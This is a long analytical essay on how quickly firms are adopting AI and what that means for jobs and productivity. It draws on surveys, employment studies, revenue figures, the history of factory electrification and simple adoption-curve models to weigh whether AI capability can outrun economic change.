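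The 32 percent includes everyone who works for a firm that uses AI, even employees who don't use it themselves. Yet in a separate survey of individuals that Allen cites, about 41 percent said in November 2025 that they used generative AI for work. The surveys aren't strictly comparable, but the most likely explanation is that many people at firms that haven't adopted AI use a chatbot for work without their managers knowing or thinking it worth reporting.

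None of these figures measures whether a firm works differently because of AI. The Banque de France, the French central bank, asked some 7,000 firms more about this between February and April 2026. Genre and Parpais (2026), in *AI is gaining ground in French firms*, report that 67 percent of firms with 20 or more employees used generative AI, mostly as an experiment or to a limited extent. Of the firms that used any kind of AI, 74 percent used it mainly for support functions such as marketing, administration and accounting, and only 14 percent used it mainly in production.

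French firms are probably not three times as advanced in using AI as American ones. The French survey leaves out firms with fewer than 20 employees and all wholesale and retail trade, and it counts firms that are only experimenting. Firm size can't explain all of the difference, because *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* reports that even among the largest American employers, only a little over a third said they used AI in August 2026. The comparable French share is 83 percent. An American manager who tried a chatbot last spring and then stopped using it should answer no to the Census Bureau's question, whereas a French one might well have answered yes.

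In the French survey, the numbers shrink quickly as the standard gets stricter. The last three rows below are approximate because they come from multiplying the shares that Genre and Parpais published.

| French firms with 20 or more employees, early 2026 | Share |
|---|---|
| Use generative AI at all | 67% |
| Use generative AI and have seen productivity gains | about 21% |
| Use AI mainly in production | about 10% |
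| Use generative AI and have cut jobs because of it (net of those that added jobs) | about 1% |

Use varied widely by industry. In information and communication, which includes software companies, 91 percent of firms used generative AI and 33 percent used it intensively, compared with 6 percent using it intensively in manufacturing. Among firms that didn't use AI, about half said they had not found a use for it and only 9 percent mentioned cost, so cheaper models alone would not persuade many of them.

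### Usage records and revenue

Surveys depend on what managers know and remember, but AI companies can see how people use their models. Anthropic publishes some of this data in its Economic Index, which matches conversations with its model Claude to the tasks of different occupations. The index also distinguishes conversations in which Claude does a task for someone from those in which it helps the person do it.

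AI use varies widely between occupations. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, sorted occupations by the share of their Claude conversations that automate a task. The average occupation in the highest group accounted for 0.73 percent of all conversations, compared with 0.05 percent in the lowest group. These records cover only one supplier and do not include information on what happened after a conversation, such as whether an insurance clerk had to rewrite a letter from scratch after Claude drafted it.

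Revenue is a more demanding measure than use because customers have to think the product is worth paying for. Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). That is a twelvefold increase. Quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent in the second quarter to about 47 percent in the third, but at that rate revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year.

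The number of businesses using AI grew much more slowly than this, by perhaps a fifth between the winter and summer of 2026 on the Census Bureau's measure. So most of Anthropic's growth must have come from customers who already used AI and started spending far more on it, from customers who left a competitor, or from abroad. The first was probably the most important, since an agent that works on a program for hours uses far more computing power than a chatbot that answers a question. That would fit the steep revenue growth that Altman described in July, as 龙 reported.

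Anthropic's revenue is still small compared with the economy. At $17 billion a quarter, it would total $68 billion a year, or about 0.2 percent of the roughly $30 trillion American economy, and some of it comes from other countries. Revenue also measures what customers spend, which may be more or less than what they gain. A bank that buys agents for all its programmers because its competitors did adds to Anthropic's revenue whether or not the bank's software improves.

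### Why young workers may be the first affected

If AI had already reorganised many businesses, the effects should show up in employment. The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used its data to follow the same group of firms, which had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time workers, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. They ranked occupations by how easily a language model could automate their tasks, divided them into five groups, and compared employment in the more exposed and less exposed groups since ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

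They found no sign of widespread job losses. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment has fallen by about 11 percent since 2022 in the two most exposed groups and risen by about 10 percent in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed groups is therefore about 19 percent below where it would be if it had kept pace with the other three (89/110 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Older workers showed no comparable gap.

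The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people into these jobs, not because they dismissed more of them. Young workers became less likely to leave their jobs in both the most and the least exposed occupations, and the drop was at least as large in the most exposed ones. The losses were concentrated in jobs where people use Claude to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid. An economic slowdown would not obviously produce that pattern, which is one of the better reasons to think AI is involved.

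But the timing is a serious problem. The Economic Innovation Group (2026), a Washington think tank, used job advertisements to show that vacancies in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, before ChatGPT existed, and then fell sharply for the rest of the year. On this view, firms stopped hiring for other reasons, and employment fell later as people left and firms didn't replace them. SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, mentions other studies that found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain, also starting in 2022.

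Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the gap kept widening through mid-2026, long after interest rates peaked. They add that by November 2022 the exposed jobs were roughly back to their relative position before the pandemic, so the later fall can't just be a correction. The reply is fairly convincing for 2025 and 2026 but less so for 2023, when very few firms made serious use of AI. A hiring slump that began for other reasons and was then prolonged by AI would fit both sets of facts.

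Education also complicates the comparison, because the most exposed jobs employ many graduates. Without any controls, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compare occupations with similar shares of graduates, the gap falls to 9 points. In a second sample, of firms they could follow only since 2021, it falls from 19 points to 6, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Something unrelated to AI may have hurt young graduates. Or AI may be especially good at what people learn from textbooks, in which case the control removes part of the effect they want to measure. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also concede in their summary of the paper, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), that the results became more sensitive to statistical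 choices once they accounted for each firm's overall hiring.

Even if AI caused the whole gap, the effect on total employment would be small. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the exposed jobs in 2022. A shortfall of 21 jobs for every 100 held by these exposed young workers is at most 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample. That is a large change for someone looking for a first job in customer service, but it doesn't show that every business is up for grabs.

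### French hires and Canadian doubts

The French evidence looks similar at first. Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues found in *Generative AI* (Banque de France, October 2026) that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations where generative AI can most easily do or assist with the work. The study covered more than 1,500 occupations. Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) reports its finding that permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen since November 2022 by 28.3 percent in the most exposed occupations and by 7.5 percent in the least exposed. The difference was much smaller for older workers. The headline of Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* put the loss at 75,000 permanent contracts a year.

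There would be about 29 percent more hires in the exposed occupations if hiring there had fallen only as much as in the others. This gap is larger than the American one, but it measures hires rather than jobs, and hiring can fall much more than employment. For example, suppose a company has 100 young employees, and normally hires 30 and loses 30 each year. If it hires only 21, and only 24 leave because they have fewer offers elsewhere, it ends the year with 97. Its hiring has fallen by 30 percent, but its employment by only 3 percent. Something like this seems to have happened in France, where terminations of contracts fell too. French workers can also take temporary contracts, which these figures don't include.

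Bergeaud and colleagues also compared firms by how much they said they used AI, and found no significant difference in total employment between intensive users and other firms. This comparison matters because most of the other evidence is about exposure. Brookings, another Washington think tank, explains that several prominent studies match employment records to measures of how exposed each occupation is to AI or how much people in it use AI. An exposure rating describes what a model could do in an accountant's job, whether or not her employer has bought one, so it is closer to measuring capability than adoption.

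Comparing AI users with non-users can mislead because firms that buy AI early tend to be large, well run and growing, and such firms hire more anyway. That may be why euro-area manufacturers and service firms that use AI more intensively tend to expect faster employment growth, as the Banque de France (2026) reported in May. If AI cut jobs at firms that would otherwise have grown quickly, the two effects could cancel out, leaving no visible difference between users and non-users.

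Statistics Canada was more sceptical. Its researchers found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, and noted that youth hiring had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). The second point doesn't contradict the French study, in which hiring also fell in the least exposed jobs. The relevant comparison is how much further hiring fell in the exposed jobs.

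The three studies' results differ partly because the studies measure different things in different labour markets. Brynjolfsson and colleagues count people in jobs, the French study counts new permanent contracts, and the Canadian study looks at hiring in general. The ADP sample also has unusually many large firms and exposed occupations, and shows a bigger gap than national surveys do. Young people's employment in less exposed jobs grew by a tenth in the American sample, so the exposed jobs stand out. A modest effect of AI would be much harder to see where youth hiring is weak across all jobs, as in Canada.

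All three are compatible with a small effect on entry-level hiring in some occupations and no measurable effect on total employment. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) similarly says that researchers can't yet determine the total effect, because too little time has passed and firms' adoption is still modest.

### Productivity

A firm can reorganise without changing the number of people it employs. If AI lets the same staff do more, productivity, or output per hour of work, should rise. Of the French firms that used generative AI, 31 percent said they had seen such gains. The gains were more common in industries that used AI intensively, and Genre and Parpais suggest that the gains depend on building AI into a firm's main work, though they say this still needs confirming. The firms' reports may also be mistaken, since the programmers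 in METR's 2025 trial believed AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, reported in March that employment had turned down over the previous two years in the industries most exposed to AI, most clearly in computer programming. The value added by the programming industry, meaning what it earns from sales minus what it pays for supplies, trended upward in both France and the United States, which combined with falling employment means higher productivity.

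People can reasonably disagree about how much of the rise is due to AI. Many technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic, and a company with too many programmers can let some go without losing output. A change in the mix of workers can also raise average output. Suppose a team has four experienced programmers who each produce 150 units of work and four beginners who each produce 50, for an average of 100. If two beginners leave and aren't replaced, the average rises to about 117, though nobody works any better. But the team's total output falls from 800 to 700, so a change in the mix can't by itself explain rising value added across the industry. AI is a plausible part of the explanation because many programmers use it and the tools have improved most at programming.

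The same effect is harder to find elsewhere. Economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis compared early adopters' reasons for using AI with what later happened in their industries. The two did not consistently match, according to TechInformed. This isn't surprising if a typical firm uses AI to summarise meetings. Saving a manager 20 minutes a day raises the firm's output only if she spends the time on something customers pay for.

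### The software business after GPT-4

Altman used the software business as his example of what he got wrong, and the accounts of established software companies support him. Adobe's Photoshop seems vulnerable to competition from AI image generators, yet the company's annual reports show that revenue rose from $19.4 billion in the 2023 financial year to $23.8 billion in 2025. Revenue at Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, grew from $31.4 billion in the year to January 2023 to $37.9 billion two years later. The company reported losing only about 8 percent of its business a year to cancellations and reductions. Revenue at Lütke's company, Shopify, rose from $7.1 billion in 2023 to $8.9 billion in 2024.

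These figures show that customers did not leave quickly, but revenue lags behind customers' decisions. Large companies often sign software contracts for several years, so a customer that decided to leave in 2025 might keep paying until 2027. A business can also be up for grabs while it still has its customers, if they would leave as soon as they saw a better offer.

Share prices are a better guide to that possibility, since they depend on what investors expect. Adobe's shares fell roughly 40 percent between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, while its revenue kept growing. In early February 2026, investors sold software shares heavily after Anthropic released add-ons that let Claude do specialised office work such as reviewing contracts. Investors can be wrong, and Adobe's shares had been expensive in 2023. Still, many investors evidently believed that what Altman predicted would happen,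 but at a different time than he had said.

In at least one case he was right about both. Chegg sold students subscriptions for homework help. In May 2023, less than two months after GPT-4 came out, its chief executive said that ChatGPT was reducing the number of new customers, and its shares lost almost half their value in a day. A student can cancel a monthly subscription in a minute and ask a chatbot instead, but a hospital that wants to replace its billing system has to move years of records, retrain its staff and persuade its auditors, so it may reasonably wait until others have tried the new system.

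Customers can also adopt AI without changing supplier. Genre and Parpais note that employees can use generative AI through products such as Microsoft's Copilot, which is included in software that many offices already have. A company that keeps buying from Microsoft may therefore be using a lot of AI. Loyalty to old suppliers, which Altman treated as a sign that the economy is slow, partly reflects how quickly those suppliers added AI. Lütke is an extreme example of a supplier adapting quickly. According to The Next Web, he rebuilds Shopify himself at night to find out what he would do if he started from scratch.

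The disruption in software affected workers before companies. Established firms kept their customers and went on growing, while the industry employed fewer programmers and young people found it harder to get hired. The forecast Altman described to Senra was about which companies would win, and it missed the effect on workers.

### Slow compared with what?

Altman said that "we've all been too ambitious", and American firms also overestimated how quickly they would adopt AI in 2023. The Census Bureau asks firms about both their current and expected use of AI. In the third quarter of that year, their answers implied that the share using AI would grow by more than 25 percent within six months. It grew by 14 percent, according to TechInformed's report on the same Bureau of Economic Analysis paper.

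Businesses have since become much better at forecasting their own use of AI. At the beginning of 2025, about 9 percent planned to use AI within six months, and by the end of June adoption was in line with that, according to the Federal Reserve. In the last quarter of 2025, just over 20 percent expected to use it within six months, and in the second quarter of 2026 just over 21 percent were using it. By the time Altman spoke to Senra, businesses as a group had not been too ambitious about their own use of AI for at least a year, so his "all" fits 2023 much better than 2026.

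Those firms were forecasting only whether they would use AI, which is much easier than reorganising around it. Progress on reorganising has been modest. More than three years after ChatGPT came out, only about one French firm in ten used AI mainly in production, even excluding the smallest firms, and hardly any had cut jobs because of it. AI tools have spread quickly and widely, but firms mostly make limited use of them, except in a few areas such as programming. Adoption has been slower than Altman expected in 2023.

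The surveys may understate how deeply firms use AI. The French survey ended in early April 2026, before most of the rise in Anthropic's revenue, and a firm that was experimenting with a chatbot in March could have been running agents by November. The surveyed firms expected AI's effects to grow. Of those using AI or planning to in 2026, 60 percent expected it to raise their productivity within three years, though only 17 percent expected a significant gain. If their forecasts prove as accurate as American firms' recent ones, most of them will still be working in much the same way in 2029.

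## Economic models and historical cases of delay

Most firms are still only experimenting with AI four years after ChatGPT came out. That alone doesn't mean the AI is weak, because firms have taken decades to adopt technologies that later transformed them. If the same thing is happening now, AI could be advancing quickly in the laboratories while most offices change little. It is harder to say how long that could last.

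How long a delay lasts depends on its cause. A habit can end as soon as a good enough product appears. The cost of switching systems can hold a firm back until a contract runs out or the old system fails. Reorganising usually takes longer, because managers have to discover which jobs and procedures the technology makes unnecessary, and regulators may have to approve the result. Some technologies also need complementary products that nobody sells yet, as an electric car needs charging points.

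Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described several of these obstacles in a February 2026 episode of Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. A programmer working alone can start using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, almost at once. At a large company, the legal department must agree and the tool must pass security and compliance checks. Senior managers have to decide that it is worth, say, $50 million, explain it to people two levels below them, and plan how to introduce it to 3,000 developers. Amodei said big companies were adopting it much faster than they usually adopt technology, but still many months later than startups.

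### Why factories took decades to electrify

Paperwork can account for months of delay, but to explain decades of it, economists usually cite the electrification of American factories. David's *Computer and Dynamo* compares the computer to the dynamo, the machine that generates electricity, to explain why rapid innovation in computing had raised productivity so little.

American factories probably first used electric motors in 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling electric power. In 1899 motors supplied only about 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery. That share passed 50 percent around 1919 and reached nearly 80 percent in 1929, according to *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999).

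*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how steam-powered factories worked. A steam engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the power down to the machines. All the shafts turned all day, even if only one machine was in use, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory. At first, owners mostly replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms.

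The large gains came when manufacturers gave each machine its own motor. They no longer needed walls strong enough to hold up the shafts, so they could build lighter, single-storey factories and arrange the machines in the order of the work. For about three decades, manufacturing productivity (output relative to the labour and capital used) had grown by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5 percent a year, and David and Wright found that growth sped up in 13 of 14 major industry groups.

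David and Wright blame this delay mainly on the cost of scrapping old plants that still worked. Habit explains rather little of it. Devine reports that in 1891 steam was also still cheaper for plants that needed a lot of power, though electricity was usually cheaper for small amounts. The price of electricity fell substantially only after 1914, when large regional utilities had largely escaped regulation by town governments. Then mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages had risen by 50 to 70 percent relative to prices, which presumably gave owners more reason to increase output per worker.

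So mill owners who kept their steam engines in 1895 were often making a sensible decision, as were companies that didn't trust GPT-4 with their payroll. Altman is right that a technology can exist for decades before it changes most workplaces. But much of the delay that looks like inertia in the factory figures ended once the price fell and engineers had worked out a better layout.

A more basic limit of the comparison is that electric motors didn't design better electric motors. Electrification shows how slowly firms adopt a powerful technology that people improve at an ordinary pace. Altman's argument depends on firms being about as slow to adopt a technology that helps to improve itself.

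### Investment that the statistics miss

Reorganisation can also make a technology look useless while firms are preparing to benefit from it. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, modelled this effect for general-purpose technologies, which have uses across most of the economy. A firm that adopts one has to invest in training and new procedures. Statisticians count the hours employees spend on this work but mostly miss the value it creates.

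Suppose a firm's 100 employees normally produce 100 units a year, and ten of them spend a year redesigning its work around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10 percent, although the firm now has a better way of working. The next year all 100 work in production and make 110 units. Measured productivity jumps by 22 percent, but the firm produces only 10 percent more than it did before the project. A graph of measured productivity dips and then climbs, roughly in the shape of a J.

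The effect was fairly large for computers. After adjusting American figures for such hidden investments, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson found that productivity was 11.3 percent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 percent above it at the end of 2017. Official statistics therefore understated productivity growth by about 0.3 percentage points a year between those dates. They also found that AI was having a small but growing effect years before ChatGPT.

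An error of 0.3 points matters to economists, but it is too small to hide a transformed economy. If AI doubled American output in five years, growth would average about 15 percent a year, which would be obvious without an adjusted measure. The hidden investment in AI may be much larger than it was for earlier software. Even so, the J-curve helps explain weak productivity only at firms that are reorganising. If a firm's employees just use a chatbot to tidy their letters, as many seem to, the firm has made no hidden investment that could raise productivity later.

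### Adoption curves and yearly doublings

A simple formula shows how far capability could run ahead during a normal adoption. Adoption often follows an S-shaped curve called the logistic:

a(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

Here a(t) is the share of firms that have adopted the technology by year t, t0 is the year in which half of them have, and k measures how fast adoption spreads. Rearranging gives k(t − t0) = ln(a/(1 − a)). The right-hand side rises from about −2.197 when a is 10 percent to about 2.197 when a is 90 percent, so that increase in adoption takes about 4.39/k years. With k = 0.4, that is about 11 years.

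For electrification, the shares in 1899 and 1929 imply a k of about 0.14, which means the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes about 31 years. The curve fits the years in between quite well. It gives just under 10 percent for 1904, when the real figure was about 11 percent, and 47 percent for 1919, when it was just over half.

AI is spreading faster than electrification did. The share of American firms that use it rose by perhaps a fifth between the winter and summer of 2026, from roughly 18 percent, which implies a k between 0.4 and 0.5. This is a rough estimate from two points half a year apart, and it counts any use of AI, however slight. Reorganisation is at an earlier stage. If 10 percent of firms have reorganised around AI in 2026, 90 percent would have done so by about 2037 with k = 0.4, or by about 2057 at the pace of electrification.

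Now suppose that some measure of AI capability doubles every year. METR's time horizon has doubled faster than that.

| Speed of adoption (k) | Years from 10% to 90% of firms | Growth in capability over those years, if it doubles annually |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14, as in electrification | 31 | about 3 billion times |
| 0.4 | 11 | about 2,000 times |
| 1 | 4.4 | about 21 times |
| 2 | 2.2 | about 4.6 times |

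With k = 0.4, if AI agents can finish 10-hour tasks when a tenth of firms have reorganised, they would be able to finish 20,000-hour tasks, or about ten years of full-time work, by the time nine-tenths have. The figure of 3 billion is mainly a reason not to extend the doubling for 31 years. But even over a few years, capability can grow much faster than use, even if no firm delays unnecessarily. If a hospital takes three years to install an AI system, capability will have doubled three times since the hospital chose it.

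In the table, k stays the same while AI gets thousands of times better, which is doubtful. Better AI gives firms a stronger reason to switch, which would raise k. It can also give them a reason to wait, because a manager who expects next year's model to be twice as good may not want to rebuild her department around this year's. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how much a firm loses to its competitors by waiting.

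### A fast loop inside a few laboratories

The simplest case for the two-clocks reading is that AI can improve very quickly even if most firms don't change. AI laboratories are unusually willing adopters of AI because their employees understand the technology, do most of their work on computers and can change their own procedures. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, predicted in *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (February 2026) that automation would expand each leading laboratory's effective workforce from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands.

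The best-known argument that AI adoption will be slow is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI's economic and social effects to be profound but to take decades. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, notes that they group AI with electricity, the car and the internet, and don't consider it boring or unimportant.

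*AI as Normal Technology* separates the invention of a method from the spread of its use. Narayanan's slides on it give examples of the steps: researchers develop a language model, companies turn it into a product such as a code editor, and individuals begin to build simple apps with it. Wider adaptation comes last and can require changes to laws and organisations. Each step has its own limits on how fast it can happen. Altman's complaint about products concerns the step from model to product, and his way of doing email concerns the step from owning a product to using it.

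*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, September 2025) gives an example that supports what Altman said about products. OpenAI had offered "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, for nearly a year, but hardly anyone used them. Use rose dramatically when GPT-5 began to choose the right model automatically. People had only needed a product that spared them from picking a model from a menu, not a smarter model or a change in their own character.

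But Narayanan and Kapoor would reject Altman's July remark. He can cite their claim that effects will be slow even if capabilities advance rapidly, but they also reject a fast takeoff. They don't think recursive self-improvement will lead to superintelligence, because AI can't remove outside obstacles by improving its own design. If they are right that those obstacles affect the building of powerful AI as well as its use, the laboratories can't keep making rapid progress on their own indefinitely.

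In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel recalls a biologist telling him and an AI researcher that her work involved looking at slides and deciding whether a dot was a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. The researcher replied that a model could easily learn to do this. Patel thinks the researcher missed the difficulty, because her job is full of small tasks like that, and other laboratories prepare their slides differently. If AI has to learn such tasks on the job, developers need access to many thousands of workplaces. Slow adoption would then limit what AI can do in ordinary jobs, but not its progress in mathematics or programming, where developers already have most of what they need.

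The argument therefore works well for research on AI and less well for office work. It allows a gap of almost any length, including the decades that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. This means it can show that Altman's remarks can both be true, but it isn't very useful for forecasting, since it fits an economy that catches up in 2029 as well as one that catches up in 2060.

### Who pays for the computing power

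The pace of AI development is tied to the pace of its adoption because laboratories need money for chips, power and data centres. Investors and lenders provide that money now because they expect customers to pay later. If customers take too long, the money runs short and the laboratories can't buy as many chips.

Amodei explained the problem using Anthropic's revenue. At the beginning of 2026 it was running at about $10 billion a year, after growing roughly tenfold in each of the previous three years. At that rate it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. If it grew fivefold each year instead, it would reach only $250 billion by the end of 2027. Data centres take a year or two to build, so Anthropic has to order long before it knows its revenue. Amodei told Patel that if he ordered $1 trillion a year of computing power and revenue came to only $800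 billion, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy.

He said this while thinking there was about an even chance of a "country of geniuses in a data center" within one to two years, or perhaps three. He was less sure how soon afterwards the trillions in revenue would arrive, and said it could take one year, two years or, at a stretch, five. So Anthropic planned for hundreds of billions. Doubt about the speed of adoption was already limiting how much computing power a leading laboratory would buy.

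How much this slows the loop depends on what the loop needs. Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford, distinguishes several kinds of intelligence explosion. In a software-only explosion, AI systems keep finding better algorithms and training methods for a roughly fixed stock of chips. In a full-stack explosion, they also design better chips and produce far more of them, which takes factories, machine tools, power plants and probably robots. (Forethought also describes a case in between, where the chips get better but their production doesn't expand much.)

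A full-stack explosion can't outpace the economy for long, because it includes a large part of the economy. Chip makers, power companies and builders would have to adopt AI and change how they work. Much like the factories of 1900, they have expensive equipment and long planning procedures. If they took 11 years to reorganise, they would slow down the explosion.

The best reply is that a software-only explosion might need very little from customers. AI researchers' productivity would have to rise faster than good ideas become harder to find, and nobody has yet shown that this happens. If it does, existing chips could support considerable progress. Slow adoption might even help for a while, since a laboratory can use chips for research when customers aren't paying to use them.

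A laboratory needs enough heavy users, not most firms, as customers, and so far Anthropic has found them. At the third quarter's growth rate of 47 percent, its revenue would reach $25 billion in the last quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $100 billion. That would match the tenfold growth Amodei described, but at the same quarterly rate the next tenfold increase would take about 18 months instead of 12.

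A difference like that adds up quickly. A hypothetical laboratory takes in $100 billion a year and spends all of it on computing power. If its revenue then grows by 50 percent a year while its spending doubles each year, it is $50 billion short in the first year, $175 billion in the second and more than $460 billion in the third. Its investors would have to provide nearly $700 billion over those three years. They might do so if they believed superintelligence was close, but they would probably want to see customers arriving before the fourth year.

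If this argument is right, the two-clocks reading holds for a few years at a time, and Amodei's upper limit of five years is a reasonable guess at how long investors could wait. If the economy took 20 years to catch up, the loop would have to slow down or run mostly on software.

### AI that could do the adopting

The strongest objection to the two-clocks reading is that the AI envisaged could speed up its own adoption. If it could install software, move records, retrain staff and redesign procedures as well as skilled people, it could remove many of the obstacles to adoption. It could also run new firms that took customers from those that refused to change.

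Patel calls slow diffusion a "cope" that people use to gloss over what the models can't do. He argues that companies hire people all the time, even though hiring is slow and risky, and that an AI system with human abilities should be easier to take on. It could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes, and a manager who was happy with one copy could add a hundred more without interviewing any. Patel also quotes the AI researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that skilled and enterprising immigrants fit into an economy immediately and that human-level AI could do whatever they do.

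Patel wrote that models keep getting more impressive as fast as the optimists predict, but "more useful at the rate the long timelines people predict". If he is right, the gap between AI's capability and its economic effects is partly a gap between two kinds of capability, doing well in tests and being able to do a job. His main example is learning at work. An editor who has worked for him for six months knows his taste and his audience, and he hasn't found a way to teach a model as he would teach her. Altman made a similar point in July when he listed continual learning among the things that models lacked.

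Some of Patel's evidence is now out of date. In December 2025 he estimated AI companies' revenue at about a ten-thousandth of what knowledge workers earn, and expected it to reach hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue is already equivalent to $68 billion a year, about 1/700 of the $50 trillion he later gave as a minimum for all human wages. The models evidently became useful faster than he expected. But AI revenue is still far below human wages, so his argument still holds in a weaker form.

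Amodei replied to Patel that diffusion is real and isn't only due to the models' limitations, and he cited Claude Code as evidence. Large companies and startups can buy the same tool, but large companies take many months longer to adopt it. The comparison is good because a missing capability would hold back both, at least when they want the tool for similar work. But it only supports a delay of months or perhaps a few years. Amodei also conceded that if a country of geniuses existed in a data centre, "everyone in Washington would know it". He evidently doesn't believe that habit could delay such an AI's visible effects by a decade.

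A better reply to Patel is that the law reserves some work for people. In most places, only a licensed doctor may prescribe certain drugs and only a human judge may pass sentence. Even if an AI could prepare a thousand prescriptions a minute, patients would still wait for the doctor to sign them, so the work left to people would set the pace, as it does in AI research. The example of immigrants supports this reply, because an immigrant programmer may start work within a week, while even a highly skilled immigrant surgeon can spend years getting a licence.

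Other tasks depend on the physical world. Amodei mentioned that COVID vaccines took about a year and a half to reach everyone, and that health workers are still trying to eradicate polio in remote places decades after the vaccine was invented. Altman had told Abram that experiments also take time, and somebody still has to manufacture and deliver a new drug afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that air traffic control still uses mid-20th-century technology, even though everyone can see the downsides of not modernising it. That delay isn't due to a lack of intelligence, and a smarter computer wouldn't obviously end it.

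New firms can't avoid these obstacles either. A bank that runs entirely on AI still needs a banking licence and depositors who trust it. Sufficiently capable AI might help people change the laws, or persuade them to, but a democracy can keep human doctors and judges indefinitely. A gap of decades is quite possible in those occupations, even with AI far better than today's.

Software, which Altman chose as his example of inertia, is different because software companies need few licences and no factories, and many of their customers can leave when a contract ends. Customers might reasonably take two or three years to replace an important system. But if AI could do nearly everything that software companies do, and those companies still had most of their customers ten years later, habit would be a very weak explanation. More likely, AI still couldn't build and maintain a product that people wanted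 to switch to.
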